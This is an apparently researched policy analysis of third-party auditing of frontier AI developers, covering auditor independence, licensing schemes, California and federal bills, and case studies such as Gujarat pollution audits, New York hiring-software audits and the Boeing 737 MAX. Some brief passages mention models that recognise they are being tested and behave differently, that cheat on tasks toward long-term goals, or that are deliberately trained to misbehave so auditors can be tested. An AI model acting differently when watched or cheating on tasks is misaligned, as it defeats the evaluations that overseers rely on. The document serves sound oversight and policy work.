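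Critics say this isn't the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The three dismissed researchers also saw the programme as a retreat. Balesni wrote that outside assessors were still bargaining for small improvements in access in his last week at OpenAI, after Altman's public commitment.

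OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics are still right that the November terms fall well short of the September pledge. Few ordinary employees can see everything in a large company, but an employee isn't normally confined to one training run or a list of approved colleagues.

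The agreements still have value. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the chosen organisations are credible and the questions are worth investigating, but that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the main job Amodei had given embedded evaluators in September.

Apollo had four months and access to training data and internal models, which resembles part of an AAL-2 audit limited to a few claims about particular models. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger but still short of AAL-3, because an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything and Anthropic withholds some details of how its models are built. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing embedded evaluators as one of five elements of frontier AI legislation. For now, each developer chooses which evaluators to admit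 and negotiates what they may see.

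## Who pays, chooses and licenses the auditors

A developer that chooses its evaluators can also choose not to invite them back. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Neither described anyone falsifying a result. This pressure is more likely to soften the wording of a report, or to make an evaluator drop an awkward question when time is short.

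### What independence consists of

An auditor's independence depends partly on its financial ties to the developer. A fee that rises if the developer passes creates an obvious conflict of interest, and most proposals ban such fees. An auditor paid a flat fee still has a reason to please the developer if it wants next year's contract. Other business with the developer can matter more than the fee. For example, Accenture's planned investment with Anthropic in embedded evaluation gives Accenture more to lose than the price of one review. Donations can also create ties, as when employees of AI companies give to a nonprofit that wants to audit their employers.

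A company that selects its own auditor can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the report, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

An auditor's freedom to publish can matter more to the public than whether it charges a fee. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its October agreement with Anthropic gives the company no veto over what METR publishes.

Staff also move between auditors and developers. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may avoid annoying it, and one who has just left a developer may be reviewing their own work. But many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned at a frontier developer, so a strict ban on such moves would exclude some of the best candidates.

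Finally, an auditor depends on the developer for access to the next model. Even a charity with plenty of its own money is as dependent as a consulting firm, because the developer owns the model. To secure access, the auditor needs a legal right to it or a contract that the developer can't easily end.

### How leniency pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. According to Keller Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, when an agency employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top AAA rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty for a bad rating was about a decade away and too small to threaten an agency, while one that refused to take part would have lost market share immediately.

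The same incentive could arise in AI. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report makes losing the client 30 percentage points more likely, the report costs the auditor an expected $1.5 million in future fees, more than it earns from the audit. An AI auditor with four frontier developers as clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, whereas a large accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one.

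A developer can also get a lenient result from honest auditors by shopping around. Suppose its safeguards are inadequate, and each qualified auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that they are good enough. If the developer is assigned an auditor, its chance of passing is 20%. If it can consult three and hire the most favourable, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, and with five it is 67%. These figures assume that the auditors make independent mistakes. Shopping around would help the developer less if the auditors used the same tests, because they would tend to miss the same problems. Requiring developers to name every auditor they approached would make the practice easier to detect.

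A good reputation is supposed to be worth more to an auditor than any one client. Scholl accepts that this incentive sometimes works, as when clients abandoned Arthur Andersen after it failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. But governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left, and the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

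Reputation may do even less to keep auditors strict in AI than in credit ratings. Loans default often enough to expose a bad rating eventually, but AI catastrophes are rare, so a lenient auditor might never be found out. Scholl adds that people buying a building usually want strict fire inspections because they would suffer in a fire. Some buyers of AI, however, might prefer a lightly checked product with better features, since much of the risk falls on other people. AVERI hopes that customers will demand rigorous audits, but these buyers would have less reason to. Insurers have more reason, because they pay for at least some of the damage.

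### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that how auditors are paid and chosen affects what they report comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

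The new audit system ran for two years at 233 plants, chosen at random from 473, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Each of the 233 plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

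Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. According to the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

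This is much stronger evidence than the case of the rating agencies, because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random. But they changed several things at once, so the overall result can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random and how much from the repeat measurements. A reform that copied only the central pool might achieve much less.

The biggest obstacle to applying the result to AI is that some audit judgements can't be checked by measurement. A technician can check an auditor's reading by putting an instrument in the chimney. An AI auditor's claim that a company's monitor recorded every session in a sample is almost as easy to recheck. But no measurement can show whether an auditor was right to judge catastrophic risk acceptably low, so auditors couldn't be paid for the accuracy of that judgement. Trying to do so might just reward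 them for agreeing with whoever did the second check.

The plants also had reason to act on an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could punish them for polluting. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor assigned at random would soon get the same company again. The experiment supports taking selection and payment away from developers, and supports repeat checks at least as much, but it doesn't show that these changes would make AI developers safer.

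### A market of licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more market-based system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete, which should give them a reason to find better and cheaper methods than a government department would.

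Fathom proposes a similar but voluntary market of licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies opt in to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it".

Fathom was the official source of California's SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). An early version of the bill shows what legal clarity might mean. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing rebutted this with evidence, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions. People suing for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the effect would have depended on how much evidence courts required to rebut the presumption.

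A voluntary scheme needs some reward, because developers otherwise have little reason to pay for an examination they might fail. But when the reward is legal protection, developers value the certificate more than the examination behind it. Banks wanted AAA ratings for much the same reason, and had no use for a closer analysis of their loans. The protection would be easier to defend if developers lost it whenever they withheld information from the verifier.

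Scholl objects that an IVO in such a market would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost, because anything else would be bad business. Scholl also points out that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a client, while a Fathom IVO could only withdraw its certificate and would lose the client's fees by doing so.

Supporters can reply that a lenient IVO risks its licence, which is worth more than any one client. Suppose the licence is worth $20 million in future income, and a lenient report protects the $1.5 million in expected fees from the earlier example. The IVO would then lose money on average by being lenient if doing so carried more than a 7.5% chance of losing the licence. The government would have to recheck enough reports to raise the chance above that level, though it wouldn't have to catch every lenient IVO. It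 would also have to be willing to revoke a licence when developers might have few other IVOs to turn to.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom also argues that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the political decision about what to do with them. Scholl doubts it, because vaccines are still a political issue despite the evidence that they are safe. A court or regulator would still benefit from a factual report that neither the developer nor a politician wrote.

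Scholl's best point is that randomly assigning IVOs, an idea reformers also discussed for credit ratings, would stop companies from shopping for lenient ones but give IVOs less reason to improve their methods, since better work wouldn't win them clients. Auditors in Gujarat could earn more by being accurate, which suggests a partial answer. An official who assigned AI audits could similarly give more of them to IVOs whose past findings had held up when rechecked. This would keep some competition, but IVOs would have to satisfy the official instead of the companies they audit.

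### Conflicts of interest under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the very largest developers, but each would choose its own IVO. The licensing rules provide most of the protection against leniency. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the applicant had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". IVOs would have to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry.

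An IVO funded by developers' fees would find it hard to be independent of the industry. The bill leaves the details to regulations, due within 180 days of enactment. It bans result-dependent fees for the compliance audit, but its provisions on IVOs neither ban such fees nor stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report. The Under Secretary could add both rules, and probably should, because judging whether a risk is acceptable leaves more room for leniency than checking whether staff followed a procedure.

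Self-auditing is a weak safeguard for independence. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had an applicant audit its own board, resources and funding sources, as the state Senate Judiciary Committee noted. An organisation can list its own conflicts of interest, but someone else should decide whether they are serious.

The power to recheck is more promising. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated measurements. For this to work, a different IVO would have to do the new assessment, which the bill allows but doesn't require. Expert panels could advise on granting and revoking licences, and Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were.

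The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified didn't keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The IVO's only defence would be to show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This would give IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses, but it may also encourage them to list every weakness they can imagine so that their reports cover anything that later goes wrong.

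The bill also reduces developers' control over what is published. If officials think the developer redacted too much from the public copy of an IVO's report, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days.

However, the U.S. House of Representatives text would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury. If an attack caused $5 billion of damage but hurt nobody, its victims couldn't sue the IVO, even one that had lied. Those who could sue would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance couldn't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

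The bill's immunity goes much further than the argument for it requires. No small auditor could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few insurers would cover one, so without protection the only willing IVOs might be those with few assets to lose. Congress could address this by capping damages at several times the IVO's fees and requiring it to carry that much insurance. The insurer would then have its own reason to check how carefully the IVO worked.

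### Pooled money and assigned auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes changing both who selects auditors and who pays them. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and distribute fees from developers that opt in. Speaking to Jefferson Public Radio, Siegel Singh compared the present arrangement to the bond market before 2008, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

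This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat system, because a developer would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. An auditor who offended one company could still expect work from the clearinghouse.

The clearinghouse would be vulnerable because developers could opt out. If five developers each contributed a fifth of the money and one left after a harsh report, the clearinghouse would lose 20% of its income and have a reason to keep the other four happy. The pressure to please developers would then have shifted from the auditor to the clearinghouse that pays it. A compulsory fee based on revenue or computing power would solve this, but Congress would have to impose it.

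Developers might also object to giving a team they didn't choose access to their most sensitive systems. They should be able to reject an auditor with a real conflict of interest or poor security, as long as they have to give the clearinghouse a reason. If they could reject any number of auditors, they could in effect choose their own.

Garcia and Siegel Singh argue for private auditors under government oversight partly because, they write, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Those decisions are also a reason to worry about the clearinghouse, because an administration with influence over it could assign a company a sympathetic or hostile auditor depending on whether it liked the company. Random assignment among qualified auditors would make this harder.

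A private fund could avoid some of that danger. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests having an outside organisation run the fund, as the Meridian Institute initially did for the AI Safety Fund. It also says this could ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. Assessors would need a record of attacking models to find weaknesses and strong security of their own. But a private fund couldn't compel anyone to contribute or to admit an assessor.

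In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for independence standards that companies could adopt without a new law. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff.

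Admitting several groups of evaluators would weaken a developer's threat not to invite one back. If one group found a serious problem that the others had missed, readers could ask why, and excluding that group afterwards would draw attention to its report. This works only if all the groups can publish. Otherwise the developer could release only the most favourable review, which would be another way of shopping for a result.

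### Who would oversee the auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects the work of firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and of smaller ones at least every three years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB is funded mainly by compulsory fees on public companies.

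An oversight body for AI auditors could read an auditor's working papers, repeat some of its tests, and ask why a problem in its notes was missing from the report. This would expose lenient audits before a disaster did. The body could also compare auditors and notice if one firm never found anything wrong.

The PCAOB's record suggests that inspecting auditors helps but isn't enough on its own. Its staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the share for all audits is probably lower. Still, 46% is high after two decades of supervision in a field with long-established rules. A body overseeing AI auditors would start with few agreed standards and would compete with developers and auditors for people who understand the tests.

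Professional accreditation would instead apply to individual auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has studied whether people who check AI systems should become a recognised profession, with training and qualifications like those of accountants. Accreditation could give auditors some protection from clients. An auditor who could lose the right to practise has a reason to refuse to sign a misleading report, and an employer would find it harder to replace them with someone who would sign.

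A single qualification for auditors may not be enough. CDT's guidelines call for experts in areas including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and for audits to examine the incentives inside the company as well as its technology. No individual has all of these skills, so it would make more sense to accredit teams for particular jobs, such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or inspecting a company's monitoring.

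Accreditation is better at showing that auditors are competent than that they are independent. The credit-rating agencies were certified and had plenty of expertise, but that did not make them independent. Strict entry requirements could even make auditors more lenient if they left developers with only a few large audit firms that the government was afraid to close.

### California's two laws of September 2026

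On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that give California the first parts of such a system. SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

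Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework.

| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | California IVO (SB 813) | Federal IVO (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire one? | No | No | Yes, if very large |
| Who chooses and pays? | The client | The client, at market rates and regardless of the result | The developer, from licensed bodies |
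| Who gets the findings? | The client | No general rule | The government and the developer together, then the public with redactions |
| Rules on changing jobs | No work on matters the person handled for the client in the past 12 months; no job talks during the audit | Part of the state's criteria on conflicts | Left to regulations |
| Main sanction | Removal from the register | Suspension or loss of designation | Loss of licence |

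AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on independence. An auditor can't check its own work, or take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A firm that designed a developer's monitoring system therefore couldn't audit that system. The auditor must describe in its report any important gaps in the access it received. The law also protects an auditing firm's employees who report their employer's misconduct to the state.

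The rule on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as the bill progressed. Earlier versions barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can't negotiate for a job during the audit but can start the day after it ends. An auditor could still go easy on a client in the hope of an offer. But a 12-month ban would have burdened specialists with only a few possible employers.

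Accountants licensed in California are exempt from AB 1405's independence rules if they comply with their profession's standards. This spares them a second set of rules, and the accounting profession has much more experience with conflicts of interest than the AI industry. But those standards weren't written for frontier models, so whether an accountant has the necessary AI expertise may depend mainly on how the profession interprets its general duty of competence.

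The law requires an auditor to give its report to the client, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. A developer could therefore keep an unfavorable report private, unless another law required it to publish. The register will help developers find auditors and help the state remove bad ones, but it won't show the public what any auditor found.

SB 813 dropped the presumption of reasonable care. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a standard identified under the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can cite the audit in its defence, and a court can decide how much it proves. This is better than automatic protection because a court could give more weight to a thorough audit than to a quick one. SB 813 also requires the working groups advising on standards to include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The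 engineers know the technology, but they would help set the rules for their employers' auditors.

Newsom's executive order of September 18 brought some deadlines forward. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and finish key work on the register by December 1 of that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

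### What the governor's experts recommended

The same order convened a group of experts to suggest stronger laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order asked the group to consider requiring frontier developers to embed an IVO in their laboratories, and requiring verification of the safety documents they file with the state. The article also mentions a proposal for third parties to write the companies' safety plans. AB 1405 forbids auditors from reviewing their own work, so the state would need one organisation to write a plan and another to check it.

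Newsom released the group's recommendations on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists its four members: Hadfield, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the Stanford professor Rob Reich and the former White House official Jason Goldman. They recommended that the state set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and that it require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

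They also wanted the state to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that they asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, though they didn't recommend this outright. The group included Hadfield, but in the market she and Clark proposed, companies choose their own regulators.

Having the state assign auditors would create its own conflict. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the same week that the recommendations came out. OpenAI might reasonably worry that a state-assigned auditor would collect evidence for the lawsuit, and so might tell its staff to say as little as possible. The legislature could reduce this problem by having a body separate from the attorney general assign auditors, with clear rules on when that body must hand over their findings.

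Another recommendation would put a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Unlike the pooled funding FAS proposes, this money wouldn't pay for audits. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, a developer that bought a more thorough audit would pay a larger surcharge. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

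The group would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That could help some outside evaluators, who often work under contract and may know about a danger their client doesn't want them to discuss. The wording would have to cover an auditing firm's employees as well as individuals the developer hires directly.

Rob Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of these recommendations is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, but CalMatters does not quote him making a similar promise about who should choose the auditors.

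## Whether audits would make frontier AI safer

An audit makes a model safer only if the auditors look where the danger is, their tests measure what they are meant to measure, the problems they find reach people who can act, and somebody fixes those problems. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of success for a given flaw, the chance that the audit leads to a repair is 0.8^4, or 41%. If the developer had only a 20% chance of acting on a report, the figure would drop to 10%, and perfect tests would raise it only to 13%.

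This calculation leaves out deterrence. A company that expects an audit may fix a broken monitor beforehand, and factories in Gujarat polluted less under the reformed audits. But a company has little reason to prepare for an audit that will probably miss the flaw or have no consequences.

Nobody has measured whether audits make frontier AI safer, and the evidence on AI audits in general is thin. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) says that audits rarely hold organisations to account and that most ways of evaluating AI lack evidence that they work. The paper's own method uses interviews, a rubric of good practice and a standard report. The researchers used it to find problems in a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and six experts gave their views on the method. But the researchers assumed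 that better processes lead to better systems, and neither tool resembles a frontier model.

### Whether auditors would look in the right place

The Center for Democracy and Technology has published eight factors that it thinks outside assessment needs in order to be effective. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

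CDT's worry about neglected harms mainly concerns civil rights. Suppose a landlord uses a frontier model to rank tenants, and the model marks down applicants from one ethnic group. An Illinois auditor would have no reason to notice this daily discrimination, because the developer's framework deals with catastrophes that might never happen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* adds that even well-run tests of a model can't by themselves prevent harm where people use it, and that the necessary expertise often lies outside the companies that build models. A housing officer, for example, may know better than a machine-learning engineer which mistakes get people evicted.

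Supporters of a narrow audit can reply that the developer's auditor is the wrong person to inspect a landlord who uses a model to rank applicants. Discrimination law already applies to the landlord, who knows how much weight the ranking carries. Courts can also compensate someone who lost a flat, but they cannot make up for thousands of deaths in a city. Specialists in biological weapons or in AI agents that escape human control are scarce, and checking rental software would take up their time.

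That reply doesn't cover harms caused by the developer's own product, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself. The developer designed the product, can change it and holds the conversation logs. Brundage and colleagues include addiction and self-harm in their audits for similar reasons, and this seems a better division of labour than limiting audits to catastrophic risk. An audit with that limit can still be useful, as long as nobody advertises it as proof that a model is generally safe.

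Auditors may also look for the wrong catastrophic risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that experts disagree about what the main risks are and how they might arise. An auditor who checks only the dangers listed in a framework will miss any that the framework omits. OpenAI's cyber threat model, for example, left out attacks that a model starts by itself. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own criteria and to widen the audit when they find something unexpected. This makes the cost unpredictable, and developers may object to that, but with a fixed checklist a company would know exactly what the auditor won't check.

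### How well tests predict behaviour in use

A test can mislead by measuring the wrong thing, which researchers call a failure of construct validity. For example, a model may score well on a hacking test by remembering published solutions. Results can also mislead when the test conditions are too unlike real use, which is a failure of ecological validity. A model may behave well with three tools in a laboratory, for instance, when customers will give it thirty.

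The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* concludes that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks saturate, with models scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. Recent models often infer that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

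The evaluators who told NPR about these problems still see value in testing. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce said evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety, though he couldn't say whether they are sufficient at a given time. Alex Mallen, who warned that results are hard to apply outside the test setting, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. This finding is useful because it concerns a serious risk, but it may not hold for the next generation of models.

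A regulator can learn a lot from an imperfect test if someone knows its error rates. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious hidden flaw, and a test wrongly flags 10% of sound models.

| Share of flawed models the test catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 10% |

If a model has a 5% chance of being flawed before a test that catches 80% of flawed models, a clean result cuts that chance by about three-quarters. If the test catches only 20%, a clean result changes the chance very little, although the audit report might be identical. For most dangerous behaviour, nobody knows the test's detection rate, because there are too few confirmed examples of flawed frontier models to measure it.

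Developers could test how well auditors find faults by planting some. A developer could secretly disconnect a monitor on a few machines, or train a model to misbehave in a specific way, as Anthropic did in 2025, and then count how many of the planted faults the auditors find. This detection rate would be too high if planted faults were easier to spot than real ones, but it would still be more useful than having no measurement.

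The weakness of the science is a stronger objection to asking auditors whether catastrophic risk is acceptable than to asking them about a company's past conduct, such as whether staff ran a promised test.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City offers a test of whether compulsory audits produce honest public reports. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and sex bias. Employers must also post the results online and tell job applicants about the tools.

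For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants the way a job applicant might. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students examined 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask what the students had missed. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both.

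The 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score heavily enough, for example by giving it more weight than any other factor. Employers judge this themselves, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance".

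The published reports probably gave too favorable a picture of the tools on the market. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the share of one group that advances by the share of the most successful group that does. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. US officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

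Those clients may have made a sensible calculation. The city's maximum fine for one continuing violation comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't violate it, but publishing one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 of them, for *Auditing the Audits*. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and considered the audits inadequate as tests of bias. One reason was missing data. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. But if another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and the 10 of them who advanced were men while the other 30 were women, the true ratio would be 0.63. Early news reports nevertheless described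 the law as making companies prove that their software wasn't sexist or racist. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, calls the general problem "checkbox compliance", in which vague terms let a company appear to have examined a risk that it hasn't.

Enforcement was weak too. The state comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's summary, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17.

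New York City's shortage of published audits is unlikely to recur in Illinois. SB 315 applies to a handful of famous companies, and its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave them much less room to decide whether the law covers them. If Anthropic or Google didn't publish an audit, reporters would notice within days. Developers must also send a redacted copy to the state, whereas New York City doesn't collect audits centrally.

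The incentive to hide bad news could carry over more easily. A critical finding could help the attorney general or a private plaintiff in another case. An Illinois developer can't legally withhold the whole report, but it chooses the auditor and first decides what to redact. Illinois will also need officials who can read a technical report and recognise a bad one. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made a similar complaint about Congress's June draft, telling the Washington Examiner that it would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

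The city's law may still have changed some behaviour. One employer told the Cornell team that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. But nobody knows whether applicants there now face less discrimination, because the people who replaced the software may also be biased, and the law doesn't require audits of their decisions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved units inside aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work, so employees examine their own company's aircraft on the government's behalf. Boeing had such a unit when the FAA certified the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020).

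Investigators focused on MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established procedure, but that limitations in it led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The majority staff's final report, quoted in the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

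An auditor who checked only whether Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process could have given them a good report. This strongly supports the complaint that a compliance audit can miss a fatal weakness. It is more worrying because aviation has decades of shared engineering standards and a regulator that can refuse to certify a plane, while frontier AI has neither.

The Boeing case is a weak argument against independent audits, however. Boeing's employees did the delegated certification work, so it resembled a developer's own risk assessment more than a third-party audit. An outsider with no stake in the plane might have questioned the assumptions about MCAS, though only if Boeing had been open about how the software worked. The case is also a single failure, remembered because it was so terrible. It doesn't show how many dangerous designs the same system caught, and passengers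 have good reason to prefer certified aircraft to uncertified ones.

Embedded evaluators are the closest comparison to Boeing's unit. They work for a different organisation from the developer, but sit beside its staff and depend on them for information. The Office of Inspector General reported concerns about undue pressure on Boeing's unit, and doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems there. The FAA accepted all 14 of its recommendations. An embedded team at an AI company would similarly need someone outside the company to check its work and to call if a manager pressures it.

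### Whether there would be enough auditors

Trade groups that oppose mandatory audits argue that no credible industry exists to carry them out. The field is small, with only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and many of their teams have just a handful of people. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) still describes AI assurance as an emerging field.

But the number of companies to audit is also small. OpenAI's contract with Apollo provides six people for four months, or 24 person-months of work. If seven developers each needed an audit of that size every year, the work would occupy 14 people full time. If each audit took five times as much work, it would occupy 70. Illinois would therefore need dozens of qualified people. For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute alone has more than 100 technical staff, though they aren't available for hire.

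Illinois also allowed almost 18 months to find auditors, from the signing of SB 315 to the start of the audit requirement in January 2028. Accounting firms can supply people who know how to examine records and test internal controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some skill could subcontract or form a consortium. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too.

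Auditors who are both experienced and independent will be harder to find. The Council on Foreign Relations expects talent to be the scarcest resource, because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably come into contact with the people under review. The same few specialists are in demand for pre-release testing, embedded teams and government jobs.

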